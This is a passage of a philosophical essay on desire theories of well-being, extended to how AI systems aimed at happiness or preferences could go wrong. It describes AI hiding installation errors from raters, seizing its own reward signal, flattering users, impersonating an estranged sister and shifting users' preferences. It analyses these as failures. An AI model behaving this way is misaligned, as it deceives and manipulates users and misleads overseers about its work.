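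Changing one's desires to fit the facts isn't always bad. Yu describes a man who badly wants to be taller but can't be. He would be much better off if he came to want the height he has. A satisfactory theory should imply that this change would be good for him but that using the desire machine would not be.

### The addict with ample supplies

Parfit had used a simpler case against the summing theory. He offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you as much of the drug as you will need, so you can always satisfy the desire at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

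You would probably prefer not to be an addict, and you might resent having to carry the drug around. But these desires could be much weaker than the one you wake up with. With invented strengths, an ordinary day looks like this:

| | Wants the injection (10) | Wants not to be an addict (2) | Wants not to carry supplies (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addicted | +10 | −2 | −1 | 7 |
| Not addicted | none | +2 | +1 | 3 |

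Addiction raises your total desire satisfaction by 4 units a day, or 58,400 over forty years, even when your regret is counted in full every day. Parfit thinks that having these desires and satisfying them is in no way better for you.

One repair would be to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it would imply that agony is not bad for people. People in agony strongly want to be out of that state, but the theory would ignore this desire because they would prefer not to have it. On his account, a sensation that nobody minded wouldn't be painful.

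Heathwood defends the summative theory. He doubts that you could crave the injection, know you were getting it and still want it while it happened, yet feel no pleasure. Parfit's own theory of pleasure seems to rule this out, because it says that any experience you want while you are having it is pleasant. And if the injections are pleasant, harmless and always available, Heathwood can't see how they differ from a cup of coffee every morning. He suspects that the word "addict" prejudices us, since a standard psychology textbook defines addiction by the distress or harm it causes. He compares your wish to be free of the drug to the guilt of someone whose strict religious upbringing taught them to disapprove of innocent pleasures. It would be best for them to lose the guilt, but if they can't, they should enjoy the pleasures anyway.

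This is persuasive if you want the experience of the injection. But you might only want to have had it, as some people feel compelled to check that the door is locked and feel nothing when they find that it is. Heathwood could then apply his distinction from *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* and dismiss the desire as a mere disposition to act, without genuine attraction. Both answers to Parfit are reasonable, but neither works against the desire machine, because its users are genuinely attracted to whatever happens and enjoy it.

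### The Brand-New Life

Heathwood gives his own case, in which the new desires bring pleasure. An eccentric billionaire offers you a life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You could never see your present friends and family again, but you would take a pill that gradually made you want all of this and stop missing your old life. Your old life is fine, with its ups and downs, but the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you would have in it.

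Heathwood says he wouldn't consider the offer and that few people who are attached to their lives would. He still thinks he would be better off accepting it. He doesn't conclude that refusing is irrational, because he agrees with Parfit that rational people need not always aim at what is best for themselves.

That explains why people might reasonably turn the pill down, but it doesn't explain how we would feel if someone else took it. Suppose a friend swallows it by accident, forgets you and her children, and is very happy in another city. On Heathwood's view, we should be glad for her sake, but many of us would be sorry for her sake, not only for our own or her children's.

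*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a similar pill, imagined by Richard Arneson. It would replace his love for his spouse, philosophy and mountain biking with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Rawls objected that theories that recommend such exchanges turn us into "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. One could avoid recommending the exchange by denying that anyone can compare satisfactions across such different sets of desires. But then we would have no reason, for a friend's sake, to stop her from taking the pill by accident.

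### Present desires and later ones

A desire theorist could reject all these offers by judging any change against the desires a person has before it. Forrester explains why this rule would nearly always count against change. People tend to work for what they want, so if you stop wanting something, you are less likely to get it, which is a loss by your present desires. The rule excludes the machine, but it also excludes growing up, since by a child's standards it was a mistake to stop wanting to be an astronaut.

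Ranking options by present desires also gives bad advice about smaller matters. Heathwood imagines someone who eats the same barely exciting food every day and has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine they would love. By their present desires, the usual meal is better for them. And if we always use the desires a person actually has, the ranking can depend on which option they choose. The Brand-New Life is worse than your old life if you refuse it, but better once you have accepted it and want it. Parfit noticed the same problem with his choice between the party and *King Lear*. He might have been glad of whichever he chose, in which case each evening, if chosen, would have been better than the other.

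The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a more careful version. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and is about to take the last tests, which we can suppose she would pass. She could instead take a pill that makes her want, just as strongly, to remain a pilot. It seems that she should take the tests, although either choice would satisfy an equally strong desire. Dorsey explains this by arguing that reasons of self-interest come from what is already good for her, and taking a pill that changes what is good for her doesn't respond to any such reason. Yu objects that the man who wants to be taller would then have no reason of self-interest to change his desire.

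Yu's own answer is that Faith probably has other desires that the story leaves out, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. If her ambition has a strength of 5 and this hidden desire a strength of 3, becoming an astronaut is worth 5 + 3 = 8 to her, while the pill is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If the pill also gives her a desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, it is still worth only 5. But if that new desire has a strength of 6, the two options are equal, and Yu accepts that she then has no self-interested reason to prefer the tests. Hidden desires reduce the value of such changes, but the desire machine adds satisfied desires without limit, and large enough gains will outweigh that loss.

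*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* recommends "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but not to create new ones and satisfy those. On these views, the addict gains nothing from the injections, and Faith gains nothing from her new contentment. But Forrester points out that someone with no desires at all would be better off acquiring some. If a severely depressed man recovers and starts to want friends and work again, it is hard to believe that getting them does him no good just because the desires are new.

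The alternative is to judge each life by the desires a person would have while living it. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. He argues that how you would feel about a life if you didn't lead it is irrelevant to what you should do for your own sake. As Forrester reads him, the better life is the one you would want more while leading it. Parfit said much the same about his choice of evening. If he would be very glad to have stayed at home with *Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the evening at home is better for him.

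This is sensible for decisions about dinner and marriage, but Forrester argues that it also supports using the desire machine. Suppose you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or an equally strong desire to take up woodworking. You are much more likely to satisfy the second, so it is better to have. By the same reasoning, a desire that is already satisfied is better still, and it would be best to want everything that happens.

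Later desires don't have special authority over earlier ones, either. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) describes someone who, when young, preferred their adventurous life to the quiet old age they expected, but now prefers the quiet life. Their youth wasn't necessarily the worse period just because the preference for the quiet life came later.

### Preferences about a life as a whole

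Parfit responded to the addict example by counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. You took the morning cravings into account when you decided you would rather not be an addict, so the theory shouldn't count them again. Without the injection column in the table, life without the drug ranks higher.

Parfit supports this answer with a choice between fifty wonderful years and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total. Parfit thinks the wonderful life is better, and he would probably prefer it whichever life he led.

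Heathwood replies with a series of lives. A life of a hundred years seems better than one of fifty wonderful years if each year is 95% as good, and doubling the length again with the same proportional loss of quality seems better still. Each step multiplies the life's total well-being by 1.9. After 45 steps each year is only about a tenth as good as at the start, and further steps lead to the dull life. Someone who prefers each life to the one before it can't consistently prefer the first to the last. The argument assumes that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), which a few philosophers deny.

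Heathwood also finds it unclear what makes a preference global. Parfit's youthful hope of becoming a philosopher wasn't about his whole life, and an addict can think about a single injection as a whole.

Even with a clear definition, the rule wouldn't answer the objection from the desire machine. It works in the addiction case because after the injection you still prefer not to be addicted. The machine changes your global preferences along with your other desires, so afterwards you would want your life as a whole to be exactly as it is, including the surgery. The complacency pill could do the same. We would then have to decide whether to count the global preferences from before or after the change, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve.

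### Desires that fit together

Some desire theorists respond by appealing to coherence among a person's desires. It seems irrational to want something and also want it not to happen, or to want an end but not the means to it. On this approach, a change of desire is rational if it makes your desires more coherent, starting from those you have. These changes are modest, whereas the machine replaces almost all your desires at once.

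Forrester objects that new observations push beliefs to become more coherent, but nothing obvious does the same for desires. Dorsey has proposed that people's judgements of lives they have lived could play this role, but the machine's users would judge their lives to be excellent. Forrester also argues that coherence is a poor guide to which changes are appropriate. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

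His most serious objection is that coherence concerns only whether you should enter the machine. If satisfied desires are what make a life good, life after the machine is still better for you, however incoherent the change that led to it. Heathwood would accept this result, since he says the same of the Brand-New Life. But it doesn't help anyone who thinks the machine's users are badly off.

### Desires that fit their objects

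Forrester responds by treating desire like other attitudes that can be right or wrong about their objects. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and a belief is fitting when it is true. He argues that a desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting when the object is worth wanting. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it contributes to well-being. The machine's users want every injustice in the world to exist and nothing to change, so satisfying most of their desires adds little to their well-being.

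The weighted sum may not give the result Forrester wants. Users also want all the good things that happen, including many they had never thought about. Suppose a woman's desire for her garden to flourish has a strength of 6. After the surgery she lets it die and wants this just as strongly, but the desire scores only 0.1 for fit, so it adds 0.6. She now also wants her neighbours' marriage to be happy and the new hospital to open, each with a strength of 6. These desires are fully fitting and together add 12, so she seems to have gained. Forrester could restrict the theory to desires about her own life, or count satisfaction in bad things as a harm. He says only that unfitting desires are worth less and may still be worth something.

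Whatever its details, Forrester's solution abandons what he calls pure subjectivism, the view that nothing beyond a person's own desires determines what is good for them. Fit can't depend on what people happen to want, or the machine could make its results fitting by changing what people want. So if the garden is better for the woman than its ruin, even though she would want either just as much after the surgery, something other than her desire must explain why. Forrester calls this a partial departure. On his theory, something still benefits people only if they want it, and what is worth wanting can differ from one creature to another, as dog food is fitting for his dog to want but not for him.

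The theory is therefore close to the hybrid theory on which well-being consists in wanting things that are worth having. It doesn't solve every problem about changing desires. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out that theories combining a person's attitudes with something else also lack a stable standard when the attitudes change. If a pill turned a contented doctor into an equally contented musician, both sets of desires would be fitting, and we couldn't tell from fit alone whether she should have taken it.

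## An AI system told to make people feel good

Nozick's tank, Forrester's neurosurgery and Arneson's pill are all offers that a person can refuse. An AI system whose goal is human happiness need not make an offer. If it is capable enough to build an experience machine, and only how people feel counts towards its goal, it has a reason to build one and put everybody inside. People's objections would matter only for the few minutes of distress involved, which the system could avoid by waiting until they were asleep. It would put people in whether they would accept the machine, as 42% did in Weijers's online survey, or refuse it, as 58% did.

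### Early warnings

People who worried about advanced AI saw this problem long before any system could act on it. In a 2007 essay, now on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would refuse a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, because he valued the discovery as well as the joy.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), also on LessWrong, explicitly uses Nozick's case to answer people who thought a superintelligent machine would be safe if its programmers told it to maximise pleasure. In his version, scientists connect your brain to a machine that gives you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can interfere. Most people tell him they would decline. Since people can be wrong about their own desires, he adds evidence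 that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. For example, mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more sign of enjoying it. He concludes that people want more than pleasure, so an AI that maximised pleasure would not give them what they want.

This is a problem for AI designers only if a system should give people whatever they want for its own sake. One reader made this point in a comment by asking whether any serious hedonist argued from what people desire. A hedonist can accept all the neuroscience and still hold that pleasure is the only thing good for people, much as Silverstein did in reply to Nozick.

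In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system achieves its stated goal in a way its designers never wanted. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. A hedonist can easily object to the grins, because they involve no pleasure, but would find it much harder to object to the electrodes.

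### Pleasure, approval and the world

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and asks an AI system what to do. Its designers could score the answer by how he feels, by how he rates it, or by what happens to his relationship with his sister. If the system tells him he was right, he may feel good and rate the answer highly while the quarrel continues. Frank advice may hurt him and get a low rating, but lead him to call her and apologise. He may also rate an answer highly out of politeness, even if it neither pleased nor helped him.

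Hedonists care about his pleasure over his whole life, not just that afternoon. Ordinary desire theorists and objective list theorists also care whether he and his sister are really reconciled. None of the standard theories counts a high rating as good for him in itself. The belief-based desire theory comes closest, since someone who sincerely gives a high rating often believes he has what he wanted.

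But ratings are easy to collect, while no company can measure a user's pleasure directly, and the sister isn't part of the conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A system meant to make people happy may therefore learn to give answers they approve of instead.

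### Looking good to the rater

Approval depends on what the rater can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training in which raters see only part of what a system does. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater reads a log of the results. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

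This example uses invented numbers to show what training would favour. A working installation is worth 10 to the user and no attempt is worth 0. A failure with a clear error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log always shows when one does. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, so the rater gives a score of 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

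| What the assistant does | Average real value | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries and shows any errors | (10 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3 | (10 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3 |
| Tries and hides any errors | (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2 | (10 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 4.7 |

The user is best off when the assistant shows its errors, but the assistant scores highest by hiding them, unless the rater thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that an empty log hides a failure. The assistant can learn to hide errors without intending to deceive, because training makes whatever behavior scores well more likely.

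Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If training finds behaviour that looks best but isn't, that behaviour differs from the best behaviour in at least one of two ways. It may make the rater overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may sacrifice real value to stop the rater from underestimating the results, which they call overjustification. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

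A developer who knows what raters will infer from each log can sometimes correct for those inferences. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. In other cases, the ratings don't contain enough information to identify what the rater values.

Lang and colleagues were writing about software assistants, but the user of an experience machine is an extreme case of a rater with partial information. He sees only what the machine shows him, and he would give it excellent ratings.

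### Agents that control their own inputs

A system might also raise its score without affecting anyone's experience, by tampering with the signal that measures its performance. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite whatever reaches its sensors, and asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would use the box to set its reward signal permanently to the maximum. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and it expects an average of *r* without the box, it will use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. That threshold is about 67% for an agent expecting 0.5 and about 91% for one expecting 0.9. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result would feed itself those observations, and one whose goal is to predict its inputs would make them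 predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because signals it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the outside world.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent to a drug user, although the agent can still reason and take in information. Nozick's machine is a closer parallel, since the agent gets the signals of success without succeeding. According to *Delusion Box*, a LessWrong reference page, Yudkowsky had already argued that an ideal reward-learner would take control of its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

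The computer scientist Bill Hibbard responded by proposing that designers define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its inputs. If the goal is for the man and his sister to be reconciled, faking the inputs achieves nothing, because the agent's model still shows them quarrelling. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* considers the objection that the model might be inaccurate, and replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems; for example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

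Hibbard's proposal resembles an ordinary desire theory because it makes success depend on the world and not on how things seem. But it protects only the agent from illusion. If the goal in the agent's model is for people to feel happy, the agent still has a reason to build Nozick's machine for them.

### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

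The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reactions. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

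Users' approval therefore contributed both in training and in the decision to release the update. But the episode isn't a clean test of the effects of training on approval, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Experiments provide better evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed that person's actions 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention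 to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical model. Those who had the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would choose the model that left people less willing to reconcile.

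These experiments measured judgements and intentions after a single conversation, not happiness. The comparison model disapproved of what the user had done, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) address both limitations in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. The sycophantic group felt better after each conversation than the other two chatbot groups did. By the end, though, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their general emotional well-being didn't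 differ from that of the other two chatbot groups.

Which chatbot is best therefore depends on the measure. Mood after a conversation was best with the sycophantic version, emotional well-being over three weeks was no better with any one version, and satisfaction with other people was slightly higher with the neutral version. When another 500 people tried all three styles and picked one to continue with, 55% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

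### Companions

Companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, are closer to Nozick's machine because they supply some of the experience of a relationship. In the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of a language model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

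In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people became more attached to the chatbots over the month, especially to the warmer ones, and felt sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which is the separation of wanting from liking that Muehlhauser described. The warmer versions improved people's mood in the moment but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. So a system scored on how much people use it could keep them coming back without making them happier.

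Evidence on whether chatbots ease loneliness is mixed. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student each day became less lonely, but a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing a one-sentence diary entry. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person. It also cites an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger, and a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot reported better well-being than students without one.

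Other studies have found worse outcomes among heavy users, but they can't show that chatbots caused them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end, after accounting for how lonely they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The estimated effects were very small, and people with shrinking social lives may have turned to chatbots for company.

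Users' own judgments can be much more favourable. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, thought the relationship had been good for them. One man's companion helped him manage stress so well that he stopped taking medication and left therapy. We can't tell from his approval whether this was a recovery or a dangerous mistake.

### The hedonist's reply

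A hedonist can accept all of this evidence. Hedonism counts the pleasures and pains of a whole life, so if flattery prolongs quarrels and makes friends less satisfying, a hedonist can object that it reduces people's pleasure later, as hedonists have always said of drinking too much. On this view, the mistake is scoring a system on a conversation or a rating instead of on lasting happiness.

This reply is correct, so the trials of chatbots can't show whether hedonism or one of its rivals is right. As long as illusions tend to break down or do hidden harm, hedonists and their critics will give designers much the same advice. Both will want the system to be honest with the man about his quarrel and encourage him to ring his sister. They disagree about illusions that would last.

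Suppose his sister never wants to speak to him again. A highly capable system intercepts his calls and imitates her so well that he believes they have made up. He talks to the system every Sunday until he dies, and is much happier than he would have been knowing the truth. His sister never finds out and loses nothing. Hedonism implies that the system has made his life better. He is in the same position as the deceived businessman, except that a program is deceiving him.

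Hedonists may answer that no designer could be sure such a deception would last, so a rule against deceiving users would produce more happiness overall. This is a good argument about present systems, but it gets weaker as systems become better at deceiving people, because it relies on deception being likely to fail.

They could also follow Bramble and say that an imitation of love can't supply all of love's pleasures. The trials hardly test this, because participants knew that they were talking to a machine. Over the month, people felt less understood by the chatbot in the study by Kirk and colleagues, but more understood in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. In a more relevant experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people AI-written answers and told some of them that a person had written the answer. Those people rated it higher and were more willing to seek advice from the same source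 again. Falsely believing that a human is responding can evidently increase people's approval, so scoring a system on approval would reward it for passing as a person.

A designer who is unsure about hedonism can still choose reality when doing so doesn't reduce happiness, as Weijers and Nicholls pointed out about equally pleasant lives. If the sister is willing to talk, the system should help the man reach her instead of imitating her. If she isn't, honesty will make him less happy, and the designer has to decide how much of his happiness to give up for the truth.

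## An AI system told to satisfy people's preferences

A designer could leave that decision to the man. If he would rather know that his sister has cut him off than enjoy a convincing imitation of her, a system that satisfies his preferences will tell him the truth. Most people want real relationships, so such a system would have no reason to put them in Nozick's tank. But it inherits the desire theory's problems. Its designer has to decide which preferences count, and the system may be able to satisfy people by changing their preferences.

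### Preferences as the target

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach to it "preferentist" and divide it into four claims:

1. People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible.
2. A rational agent, human or artificial, maximises expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probability.
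3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They reject all four. Against the third, they argue that people's preferences change over time, differ between contexts and are often incomplete. Someone choosing between careers in music and medicine may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't make them prefer it. A system that gives every option a single score has to rank the two careers anyway.

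Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think developers misdescribe their own methods. A rater who marks which of two answers follows the instructions better is judging the answers, not reporting which would make the rater's life go better. So training on such ratings already teaches a system to meet the standards of a role. The researchers would make this the explicit aim. For a general-purpose system, the role is that of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what people want, helps them with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and may refuse to harm others.

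This is a standard for how an assistant should behave, not a theory of well-being, so a hospital's system couldn't use it to determine which of two patients would benefit more from a treatment.

### Preferences, interests and flourishing

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could follow: a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or moral values.

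Revealed preferences are a poor guide to what is good for people. People choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. Heathwood also distinguishes between being disposed to get something and being attracted to it, and a choice may show only the disposition. A system that observes a man checking his phone at two every morning could infer that he wants more notifications, although nothing about the habit appeals to him. Informed preferences avoid some of these mistakes, but Gabriel points out that a perfectly informed person can still want to harm himself.

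A system that followed people's interests would promote goods such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about which aims are rational. But he considers interests an incomplete guide, because stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, which could leave people free to direct a system within limits. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

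More recent work tries to promote people's interests without taking the choice away from them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people flourish. By flourishing they mean health, satisfaction with life, purpose, good character and close relationships, in proportions that vary between people and cultures. They reject both paternalism and satisfying preferences regardless of whether those preferences are appropriate. Instead, they propose that users choose the goals. One person might authorise a system to hold her to her long-term plans, while another might choose one that just follows instructions.

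The proposal therefore still relies on preferences, but on preferences about what kind of help to receive. It resembles Parfit's answer to the addict case, which counted only preferences about one's life as a whole, and has the same weakness. A system that can influence what people want for lunch may also be able to influence which goals they authorise.

### Serving a wish without benefiting the wisher

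Suppose a woman reads about a sick stranger and tells her AI assistant to give £50 a month towards his treatment. She will never hear whether he recovers. If Parfit is right, the stranger's recovery won't make her life go better, and the payments will make her slightly poorer.

This is no reason for the assistant to refuse. The money is hers, the cause is good, and she has decided what to do with it. Parfit's case is about what benefits her, not about which of her wishes deserve help. It shows why a system shouldn't follow only its user's interests. Gabriel defines following those interests as doing what is best for the user, and a system that took this literally would block most of its user's generosity.

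The distinction matters more when a system adds up benefits. Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment and two patients. Patient A wants it with strength 10 and patient B with strength 8, and these strengths accurately reflect how much each would benefit. Five people who once read about B also want B to have it, each with strength 1. They will never learn what happened. If a satisfied desire adds its strength and a frustrated one subtracts it, the totals are:

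| | Treat A | Treat B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +10 | −10 |
| Patient B | −8 | +8 |
| Five well-wishers | −5 | +5 |
| Total of all desires | −3 | +3 |
| Total of the patients' own desires | +2 | −2 |

A system that adds up every desire will favour B, while one that adds up only the patients' desires for themselves will favour A. If the well-wishers gain nothing from B's treatment, the first system is counting benefits that nobody receives, and A loses the treatment as a result.

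A theorem of Harsanyi's seems to support adding up preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it assumes that the people and the system all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine which preferences belong in the sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it applies most naturally to "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare. They distinguish these from preferences about what would be best overall, and from whatever preferences a developer happens to collect.

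The usual way of collecting preferences makes the problem worse. Training on many people's comparisons is equivalent to using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their position in each person's ranking. With only two options, this is a simple majority vote. A ranking doesn't record that A needs the treatment more, so B would win by six votes to one, and even a vote of the patients alone would be a tie.

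### Should well-wishers count?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished "personal" preferences, about what one gets oneself, from "external" preferences, about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. If people who never swim want a town to build a pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' interests count once through their own preferences and again through their admirers'. He was especially worried about prejudice, since widely despised people would receive less for that reason alone. Gabriel cites Dworkin in warning of a related danger, that a system could restrict people's private lives because others disapprove of them.

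Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as malice, envy and sadism. That wouldn't help patient A, because B's five well-wishers are kind. He later proposed excluding all external preferences, including kind ones, partly because counting them gives extra weight to people with many friends. Under that rule, A gets the treatment.

Some researchers try to represent concern for others with recursive utility functions, in which one person's utility includes a share of another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. These functions may describe people's motives well, but adding up the utilities exaggerates the double counting. Suppose two friends each have 10 units of utility from their own lives, plus half of the other's total. Each then has 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. A stranger with an equally good life and no friends has 10, so a system that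 maximised the sum would give each friend twice as much weight as the stranger.

There is still a case for counting some of these wishes, because B's well-wishers do benefit if Lukas is right and the unrestricted desire theory is true. A designer who gave his view a probability *p* could multiply the strength of their wishes by *p*. Treating B would then be worth 8 + 5*p*, which exceeds A's 10 only if *p* is above 40%. But the required probability falls as the number of well-wishers grows, and with five hundred it would be only 0.4%. A designer who takes this approach would then have to be almost certain that Lukas is wrong for the system to treat A instead of B.

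Excluding every external preference also seems too strict when people are close. If B has a young daughter, B's recovery will shape her whole life. Dworkin's distinction can partly account for this, because she also wants things for herself, such as growing up with a parent. But a father in exile who wants only that his child be well wants nothing for himself, and readers who think the child's death would make his life worse will want to count his preference.

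The best reason for listening to well-wishers is that they can have reasonable opinions about what should be done, whether or not they benefit. Childless residents of a town, for example, may want it to build a school because they think every child deserves one. Ignoring them would leave the decision to the parents. A system can take such opinions into account when people are deciding what rules it should follow, without counting the outcome as a benefit to every resident who wanted it. B's well-wishers could then argue publicly that hospitals should give priority to patients like B. If they persuaded others, the rule would apply to every such patient, including those with few friends.

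Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of preference conflict. Most users might say yes if asked whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories. Their answers would be reasonable evidence of what they enjoy, but not of whether anyone should build the chatbot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

### Raising the score by changing the person

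Even a system that counts only people's desires about their own lives can score well by making people want what is easy to provide. The desire machine did this by surgery, but persuasion might be enough.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly, feeling content and approving of what the assistant did, though the Alice who made the original request would have been horrified.

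Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them the first time, so the action scores −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, it breaks even after two showings and comes out ahead after three, so its best strategy is to convert him.

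Most readers will object that the converted Bob's opinion shouldn't count. But the same numbers could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the others. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine which preferences should have authority. They compare eight standards:

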